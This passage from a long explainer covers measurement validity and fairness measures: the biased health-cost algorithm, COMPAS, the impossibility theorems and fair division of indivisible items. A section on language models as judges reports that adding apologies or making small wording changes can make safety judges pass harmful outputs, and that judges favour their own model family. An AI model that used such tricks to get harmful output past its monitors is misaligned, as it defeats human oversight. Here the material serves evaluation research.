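where R is the score, Y is some outcome and E stands for the average. With spending as the outcome, the condition roughly held. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With illness as the outcome, it failed. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores, so the gap was not just a matter of how doctors record diagnoses.

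Both results follow from a difference in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even insured people may miss care because they lack transport or time off work, and distrust and discrimination probably also reduce the care Black patients receive. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

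To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity, but it is not a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a program can only predict.

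The researchers then trained three new predictors, changing only the label, which is the quantity a predictor learns to predict. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients whom one predictor ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
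|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the program. If the hospital wants to prevent emergencies, the switch sacrifices almost nothing, since the patients selected under each label account for nearly the same share of avoidable costs. If it wants to reach the patients with the highest spending, the switch works less well, since the patients selected by chronic conditions account for about a quarter less of total spending.

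Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. But a count of conditions is still a proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record of "no disease" may only mean that nobody tested the patient. If people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness,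 the new label will still underestimate their health needs.

### What has happened to such tools since

In October 2019 New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). By then the researchers and Optum had begun working on a better label for a future version, and the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free.

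Choosing a label systematically has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents the AEquity method and tests it on the same three labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. But the method can compare only labels that someone has already collected.

Practice has changed less than this might suggest. Researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use a patient's race. Removing race would not have helped with the cost algorithm, which never used it.

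The Biden administration issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* explains that lawsuits and changes of administration have left the scope of such protections uncertain. Federal requirements are also being narrowed, which leaves more responsibility to the health systems that buy these tools. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, gives them sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it.

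### Would validity testing have caught the fault?

Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity testing could have exposed the problem with the cost algorithm. Spending reflects access to care as well as illness, which is a failure of content validity. Patients with equal predicted spending did not have equal health, so predictive validity fails too. On discriminant validity, they note that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, when the large racial disparities in American health would suggest a higher share. This last sign is easier to recognize in hindsight, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, and someone who knew nothing about their health might have found 18% reassuring.

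Adebamowo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their view, the algorithm would have passed a conventional test of construct or predictive validity, because spending reliably measures how much care people use. They propose that reviewers assess "representational veracity", meaning whether data still truthfully represent people at the point of use.

The two papers test spending against different constructs. Spending is a valid measure of how much care people use, but not of how much they need. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, so Jacobs and Wallach have the better argument here. Adebamowo and colleagues include Jacobs and Wallach's question in their own list of prompts for reviewers, asking whether the proxy tracks the intended construct in every population where people will use the model.

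The papers also define validity differently. Adebamowo and colleagues limit it to whether a measure captures the construct it claims to capture, and treat whether that construct is the right target as a separate ethical question. Jacobs and Wallach follow a tradition that counts the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, so for them validity includes much of that ethical question. They also distinguish predictive validity from engineers' routine check on held-out data, which the cost algorithm would have passed.

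Adebamowo and colleagues describe more accurately what people in the industry did. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Even a comparison with illness could have missed the fault if it had pooled all the patients, because sicker people do generally cost more. The tests Jacobs and Wallach describe work only if someone names need as the construct and then compares groups. A vendor can also avoid these tests by selling its product as a forecast of spending and leaving the hospital to treat the forecast as a measure of need. A reviewer who asks about the target, as Adebamowo and colleagues recommend, would catch that. Their ten prompts are still a proposal, and no trial has shown that reviewers who use them find more faults.

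### Language models as judges

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's output, for example on how well a summary reads or whether an answer is safe. The grade is a proxy for a human rating, which is itself a proxy for quality. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) assess this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's tests and argue that enthusiasm for it exceeds what the evidence supports.

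Early studies mostly relied on convergent validity, accepting a model as a judge if its scores correlated with human ratings. That works only if the human ratings are sound, and researchers have often collected them with vague instructions or undefined criteria. Some studies have also given the model different instructions from the human raters. In SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, where fluency meant well-written, grammatical sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used SummEval to validate model judges. One gave the model a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition. The third used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. These differences make a high correlation hard to interpret.

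The judges also mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Adding an apology to an unsafe text can lead a safety judge to pass it as harmless, and in one study small changes to the wording made judges misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs. Scores can change with the order of the answers, and judges tend to favour answers from models in their own family. Their explanations sound plausible, but that is only face validity unless someone checks that the stated reasons produced the score.

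Consistency can also mislead. On contested subjects such as hate speech, model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. A developer may take this agreement as a sign of quality when the judgments leave out important disagreement among people.

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and an apology or a change of order may affect newer ones less. But a better model can't fix flaws in the human ratings. A developer who wants to rely on a judge can have people rate a sample of the same texts, using the same definition and scale as the model, and compare the scores separately for each kind of text. Pooling all the texts could hide a fault in the scores for one kind, just as pooling patients could have hidden the fault in the cost algorithm.

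## Choosing a fairness measure for decisions about people

A team that has a label it can defend still needs a way to tell whether its predictions treat different groups fairly. Most proposals compare a statistic about the predictions across groups. There are many such statistics, they can rarely all be equal across groups at once, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them measures fairness.

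### A table of right and wrong predictions

Suppose a program flags some people as likely to have a property, such as a disease or a future conviction. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the program flagged them and whether they have the property. "Positive" here means only that the program flagged the person, which may be bad for them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
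| Has the property | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Does not have it | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Researchers fill in this table separately for each group and check whether one or more of the following quantities come out the same.

| What should be equal | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | The share of the whole group that the program flags |
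| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Among people without the property, the share wrongly flagged |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Among people with the property, the share missed |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Among flagged people, the share who have the property |

Equal flagging rates are also called statistical or demographic parity, equal precision is called predictive parity, and equality of both error rates is called equalized odds.

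Calibration applies to scores instead of flags. Among people with a score of z, a share z must have the property, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = z, group) = z for every z,

where S is the score and Y is 1 for people with the property. A calibrated score doesn't guarantee equal precision, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out. If a program flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and those people all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, its precision is 90% in the first and 60% in the second, although every score is accurate.

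Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar predictions. The definition doesn't include a measure of similarity, so somebody has to supply one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that this measure is specific to the task. A lender, for instance, would have to decide how similar two applicants are if they have equal incomes but different debts.

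Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different demographic group. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* attributes this definition to a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues. Applying it requires causal assumptions about what else would have been different. For example, if a program for hiring programmers favours people who studied mathematics, testing its decision about a woman who studied history requires deciding whether she would have studied mathematics if she had been a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society, so a program may be using sex even if nobody's sex is in the data. Weinberger replies that causal tests of discrimination still work if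 they focus on the signals of sex or race. People who disagree about this will disagree about whether the same program is counterfactually fair.

### Why the measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR be the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. In a group of n people, pn have the property, and the program correctly flags TPR × pn of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four right ones. All the wrong flags fall on the (1 − p)n people without the property. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of those people gives

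FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova's argument rests on an identity which implies that if two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a program has a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
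|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person without the property is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The designer can remove this difference only by creating another. If the program wrongly flags 20% of the people without the property in group B too, while still catching 160 of the 200 who have it, it makes 160 wrong flags there and its precision falls to 50%. If it wrongly flags only 5% in group A and keeps its precision at 80%, it can flag just 125 people there and catches 100 of the 500 who have the property. Equalizing the flagging rates doesn't help either, because flagging 500 people in group B would mean flagging at least 300 who don't have the property.

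### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS score brought this conflict to public attention. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low". The analysis treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

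| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above "low" | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, answered that precision was about the same in both groups, and other researchers found that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova then showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, any score with equal precision must differ between the groups in at least one of the two error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but a large gap remained at a higher cutoff.

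The identity also shows how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If precision and the true positive rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. It was 1.9 times as high, and the extra difference arose mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters built their dataset. The mistake inflated the overall rate of reoffending to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. It also distorts precision but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

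### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result, which covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
3. People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions adapt equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where everyone is correctly given a score of 0 or 1. The other is equal base rates across groups, where giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions. That score would be useless in practice, and finding the most accurate score that meets the conditions can be computationally hard.

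The proof is short. Because the score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the property, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to be the same in both groups. But x must equal 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50%, and a quarter of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 20%. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

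Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives an identity for calculating how close a calibrated score can get. Suppose that in the group with the 20% base rate, people with the property have an average score of 0.68 and people without it 0.08, a difference of 0.6. The two between-group gaps in conditions 2 and 3 must then average 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12, where 0.3 is the difference in base rates. For example, the averages in the other group could be 0.80 and 0.20. Better prediction narrows the gaps only gradually.

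Adding equal flagging rates to the list creates more conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola compare the three main kinds of measure: equal flagging rates at every cutoff, equal error rates at every cutoff, and scores with the same meaning in both groups. They show that when base rates are unequal, any two of these conflict unless the score is useless or perfect. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives the version for flags, in which the only way to have both equal flagging rates and equal error rates is to select people at random, as a court would if it jailed 35% of defendants by lottery.

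### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's, and it does not settle which measure to give up. It also does not justify every gap in error rates, since a program's gap may be larger than the base rates require, perhaps because its data about one group are poor.

The base rates may be wrong. In the earlier example, two districts have the same rate of reoffending but different rates of arrest. The theorem doesn't rule out meeting all three conditions for reoffending itself. The conflict arises only when people use arrests to measure reoffending.

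Base rates can also change in response to the decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people whose choice to comply with a rule depends partly on how it classifies them, and proves that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. The paper also describes Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions under which a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because calibration is a property of the score, and the precision of the decisions will still usually differ between groups.

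Even passing every test would not show that a program is fair. Researchers in educational testing found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, and many more measures have appeared since. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, any program will violate some measure, however many others it satisfies, even when the groups have equal base rates. However, their definition of a measure includes almost any comparison of averages between the groups, and many of those differences would bother nobody. The result is a good reason to distrust checklists, but it gives little reason to think that every program is unfair.

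### Coins in two rooms

If the measures can't all be satisfied, perhaps most of them are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this with an invented case. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

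Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Flagging rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
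| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven measures, and the program violates all of them except calibration. The numbers differ between the rooms because most people in room A have coins that clearly favour one side, while everyone in room B has a nearly fair coin. If the program is perfectly fair, as it seems to be, then none of the other ten measures is necessary for fairness.

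Critics answer that race is not like a room, and Hedden agrees that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how coins land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises another reply, that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

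Hedden's coin example refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates in every possible case, since one counterexample is enough. It does not refute the narrower claim that fairness requires them where group membership has affected people's chances. A court can't infer from the example that the gap in its own error rates involves no unfairness, and Hedden allows that such a gap may be evidence of unfairness.

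Calibration is open to objection too. Hu argues that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will generally be miscalibrated for others, so it doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but overstated women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that among people in Broward County with a score of seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for men and women, which conflicts with the idea that a fair program should ignore sex. Hedden would rather give up that idea than calibration.

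### How risk is spread within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel have a more practical objection to comparing error rates. If c is the harm of detaining someone and b is the benefit of preventing a violent crime, then detaining a person whose risk is r makes sense when rb > c, or r > c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime has a threshold of 25%. Applying that threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike. But error rates and precision also depend on how many people in a group are far above or below the threshold, so they will usually differ between groups.

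In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. If the common risk threshold for jailing defendants is 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates is to raise it to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, contradicting its own explanation.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed, while a Black defendant with a 28% risk would be released. Because most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that Black communities would bear much of the harm from the more lenient threshold, and both groups could end up worse off.

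False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. In group A from the worked example, the program wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. Suppose the police then arrest 500 more members of the group for minor drug offences, and the program flags none of them and none reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though the same 100 people are wrongly flagged and 500 more have been arrested.

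This is a strong argument if the risk estimates are right and one threshold suits everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that either assumption can fail. Arrests for minor crimes may overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, which is why some tools predict only violent crime. Detention may also do more harm to people who are already disadvantaged, and Long argues that thresholds should differ when the harm from errors differs.

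Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize calibration too. Suppose people in one district default on 30% of their loans, whatever their race, and a bank gives everyone there a score of 0.3 without looking at income or credit history. The scores are calibrated by race. If most Black applicants live in that district and the bank lends only to people with scores below 0.2, it will reject most Black applicants, including those with excellent finances. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

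### Settling for nearly equal

Few people would call a program unfair because its error rates differed by half a percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore required precision and both error rates to be only close between groups, not equal. They counted the combinations of rates that satisfy the identity in both groups, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. A tolerance of five points still allowed many solutions for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points.

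Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for lists of people to flag that kept all three measures close without losing precision. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates were 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones, such lists existed at almost any length. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, there were none. But the researchers chose the lists using people's actual outcomes, which nobody has when making the decision, so a program that has to predict the outcomes may not find such lists even where they exist.

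A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. In the worked example, suppose the program flags so few people that it catches only 24% of those with the property in each group, still with a precision of 80%. It then wrongly flags 30 of the 500 people without the property in group A, or 6%, and 12 of the 800 in group B, or 1.5%. The gap of 4.5 points is within a tolerance of five, but people without the property are still four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The program also now misses 532 of the 700 people it was meant to find.

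A team that needs only equal precision can get a firmer guarantee. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision. It also proves that if the scores are slightly off, precision differs between groups by at most twice the largest calibration error. For example, if the largest calibration error is three percentage points, precision differs by at most six percentage points.

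All of this assumes sound data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled their data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual fairness measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

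### Changing the decision instead

Hedden advises looking beyond the algorithm when a fair prediction leads to an unjust result. The best remedy may be to change how people act on the prediction, or to change the conditions that produced the difference in base rates. Hedden compares this with charging drivers to enter a crowded city, which is hard on the poor. It may be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to abandon it or add complicated exemptions.

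Chouldechova's work makes it possible to calculate how much a change in the stakes would help. Suppose a flag raises a defendant's penalty from t_min to t_max. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂).

With the false positive rates that ProPublica found, the second term is about 0.21. If a flag means 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend spend an average of 6.4 more days there than comparable white defendants. If it means two extra days, the difference falls to 0.4 days, even though the error rates are the same. If a flag brought help with housing or addiction instead of jail, a higher false positive rate might be an advantage.

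In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as a bank's profits. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. Welfare is closer to what most people care about, but it is harder to measure than an error rate, and someone has to decide how to compare one person's welfare with another's.

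### Matching the measure to the harm

One way to choose is to ask what would justify treating two people differently. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, which resembles the formula from Truong and colleagues. If what a defendant would do after release justifies detention, people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention in both groups, so false positive rates should be equal. If the justification is the risk that can be estimated in advance, equally risky people should be treated alike, which a single threshold ensures. In cases like jury service, where nothing about eligible citizens justifies a difference, flagging rates should be equal.

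The choice of measure also depends on what happens to a person who is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. The table covers the other measures in the same way.

| Measure | Harm it tracks | When it is the wrong measure |
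|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | One group gets less of a benefit, such as jobs or college places | The flag should follow a real difference, as in screening for a disease more common in one group |
| Equal false positive rates | Innocent people in one group carry more of a burden, such as jail or an investigation | The flag brings help, or the police have changed whom they arrest |
| Equal false negative rates | People in one group who need help don't get it | The flag is a punishment, and the worry is about people who don't deserve it |
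| Equal precision | Flags are less reliable in one group, so more of the resulting investigations are wasted | The groups differ in how many clear cases they contain, as in Hedden's rooms |
| Calibration | A score misleads its reader about one group | The score leaves out relevant information, as in redlining |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get different results for no good reason | Nobody can defend the measure of similarity |
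| Counterfactual fairness | Race or sex changes the result | The causal story is in dispute, or ignoring sex would overstate women's risk |

None of these measures can correct for inaccurate labels. If arrests are a poor record of reoffending, the false positives include people who did reoffend and the true positives include people who didn't, so equalising those numbers has no clear meaning.

A court or an employer should publish the other measures alongside the one it chooses, because a single figure can hide a large gap on another measure. It should also decide in advance how big a gap it will accept, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever figure makes the program look better.

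## Choosing a fairness standard for dividing things that cannot be split

The fairness measures that suit courts and lenders compare groups of people. When heirs divide an estate, only a few people are involved, and each can judge the result by their own preferences. Research on fair division has based fairness on such preferences for eight decades (Procaccia, 2020) and has produced exact definitions. No method can guarantee the strictest of these when the items are indivisible, so mathematicians have weakened them to find versions that a method can always satisfy.

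### Proportional and envy-free shares

Suppose n people are dividing some items. A division is proportional if each person's share is worth at least 1/n of the whole to that person. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another's share to their own. In symbols, let vᵢ(S) be the value that person i places on a set of items S, and let Aᵢ be person i's share. An envy-free division satisfies

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every two people i and j.

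Most of this research assumes that values are additive, so a share is worth the sum of its items. Shoes are an exception, since a left shoe is worth little without the right one. With additive values, every envy-free division is proportional, because a share worth at least as much as each of the n shares is worth at least their average. A proportional division is always envy-free for two people but not always for three, since someone with exactly a third of the value may still envy a person who has half.

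Two people can divide land without envy if one cuts it into two pieces that he or she values equally and the other chooses. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) traces this method to Abraham and Lot in the Book of Genesis.

Suppose two sisters inherit a piano that they both want. Whoever goes without it has less than half of the value, so no division is proportional, and less than her sister, so no division is envy-free. A coin toss would give them equal chances, but the loser would still envy the winner. They could sell the piano and split the money, but that doesn't help if they want the piano itself.

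### Ignoring one item

A weaker standard tolerates envy if it is small. Under envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), I may envy your share as long as there is some item in it without which I would not. Under envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), my envy has to disappear whichever item I ignore, even the one I value least. Both standards use the inequality

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g).

EF1 requires it for at least one item g in Aⱼ, and EFX requires it for every item in Aⱼ.

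Suppose the sisters also inherit a painting and a clock, and both value the piano at 10, the painting at 6 and the clock at 5. Half of the total is 10.5, and no split gives both of them that much. They can divide the three items in four ways, ignoring who gets which share.

| Split | Values | EF1 | EFX | Product of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano / painting and clock | 10 and 11 | Yes | Yes | 110 |
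| Piano and clock / painting | 15 and 6 | Yes | No | 90 |
| Piano and painting / clock | 16 and 5 | No | No | 80 |
| Everything / nothing | 21 and 0 | No | No | 0 |

If Dora has the piano and the clock, Ella envies her. This split is EF1 because ignoring the piano leaves Dora with 5 against Ella's 6, but it is not EFX because ignoring the clock still leaves Dora with 10. If Dora has only the piano, she envies Ella slightly, but her envy disappears whichever of Ella's two items she ignores.

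When there is only one item, giving it to anyone satisfies both standards, because ignoring that item leaves nothing to envy. The hospital with one intensive-care bed could therefore give it to Anna, Boris or Clara, and the allocation would be EFX.

### Taking turns

The simplest way to reach an EF1 division is to take turns. People pick one item at a time, always in the same order, until nothing is left. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a 2022 survey, gives a short proof that this works for additive values. Suppose Dora picks before Ella. In every round, Dora could have taken the item Ella takes next, so she values her own pick at least as much. Dora therefore never envies Ella. Ella may envy Dora, but if Dora's first pick is removed, Ella is in effect picking first in every round, so she no longer envies Dora.

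The proof relies only on a person's own choices, so anyone who always picks their favourite remaining item is protected, even if the others pick strategically.

Taking turns does not guarantee EFX. With the three items above, Dora takes the piano, Ella the painting and Dora the clock, which is the split that fails. In a "snake" order, which reverses direction after each round, Dora picks once, Ella picks twice, and the result is EFX. In *First In, Last Out*, Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) looked for picking orders that guarantee EFX however people rank the items, assuming that with m items, each person's top item is worth m points, the next m − 1, and so on. For five or more people who all compare themselves with one another, the longest such order is the snake with two items each. If people stand in a line and compare themselves only with their neighbours, the limit rises to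 about four and a half items each. For ten people and twenty rounds, their formulas imply that ordinary turn-taking guarantees only that nobody envies another person once any six or so of that person's items are ignored, and the snake is barely better.

When values are not additive, a different procedure still guarantees EF1, provided that an extra item never makes a share worse. An organiser hands out the items one at a time, always to somebody whom nobody envies, so any new envy would disappear if that item were removed. If everybody is envied by someone, there must be a circle of people who each envy the next. The organiser gives each person in the circle the share of the person they envy, and repeats this until there is somebody whom nobody envies. The organiser can then hand out the next item.

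An EF1 division can still waste value. Suppose the sisters have different tastes and also inherit a rug.

| | Piano | Painting | Clock | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ella | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If Dora picks first and they take turns, she gets the piano and the clock, worth 11 to her, and Ella gets the painting and the rug, worth 5. But if Ella took the piano and Dora everything else, Dora would have 12 and Ella 10. Both would be better off, so the turn-taking result is not Pareto efficient. (A division is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.)

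### Multiplying people's values

Nash welfare is the product of the values that people place on their own shares. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with additive values, every division with the largest possible product is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. In the four-item example, the division with the largest product, 120, gives Ella the piano and Dora the rest, and it also happens to be envy-free. In the three-item example, the EFX split has the largest product, 110 compared with 90.

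The efficiency part is easy to see. If one person could gain without anyone else losing, the product would rise, so it wasn't the largest. (This assumes that everyone can get something of value. If there are too few items for that, the rule begins by giving something to as many people as possible.)

For the EF1 part, suppose that Ella would envy Dora whichever single item she ignored. Let e be the value of Ella's share to Ella, d the value of Dora's share to Dora, and t the value of Dora's share to Ella. Each item in Dora's share is worth some x to Dora and some y to Ella. The x's add up to d and the y's to t, so for at least one item x/y is no more than d/t. Moving that item to Ella changes the product from de to (d − x)(e + y), a difference of

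dy − x(e + y).

Ella would still be envious if the item were removed, so e + y is less than t. Then x(e + y) is less than xt, which is at most dy, so the difference is positive. (If x is zero, the difference is dy.) The move therefore raises the product, so the original product was not the largest.

Maximising the sum of people's values gives no such protection. If Dora values two items at 10 each and Ella values them at 9 each, the largest sum comes from giving Dora both. Ella then gets nothing and the product is zero, so maximising the product gives them one item each. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) reports that among rules that maximise some measure of people's total welfare, only the product guarantees EF1. It proves that this holds even if the standard is relaxed to let people ignore any fixed number of items.

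The product was also the only one of the three rules in the hospital example whose choice did not change when Boris switched to a different rating scale. It therefore fits well with standards based on envy, since whether I envy you depends on which of our shares I value more, not on the scale I use.

The guarantee depends on additive values. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) gives an example with two people and eight items in which every EF1 division is inefficient. The values are submodular, meaning that an item adds less to a share that already contains more, as a second umbrella adds less than the first. With two people and seven items or fewer, some division is always both EF1 and efficient, as long as every extra item adds value. Even with additive values, finding the division with the largest product can be very hard for a computer.

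### How far EFX can be guaranteed

Caragiannis and colleagues proposed EFX, a fairness standard for indivisible items, in 2016. Caragiannis told Quanta Magazine that it is the closest thing to fairness the field has for such items. After the standard was proposed, the field's best-known question became whether an EFX division always exists.

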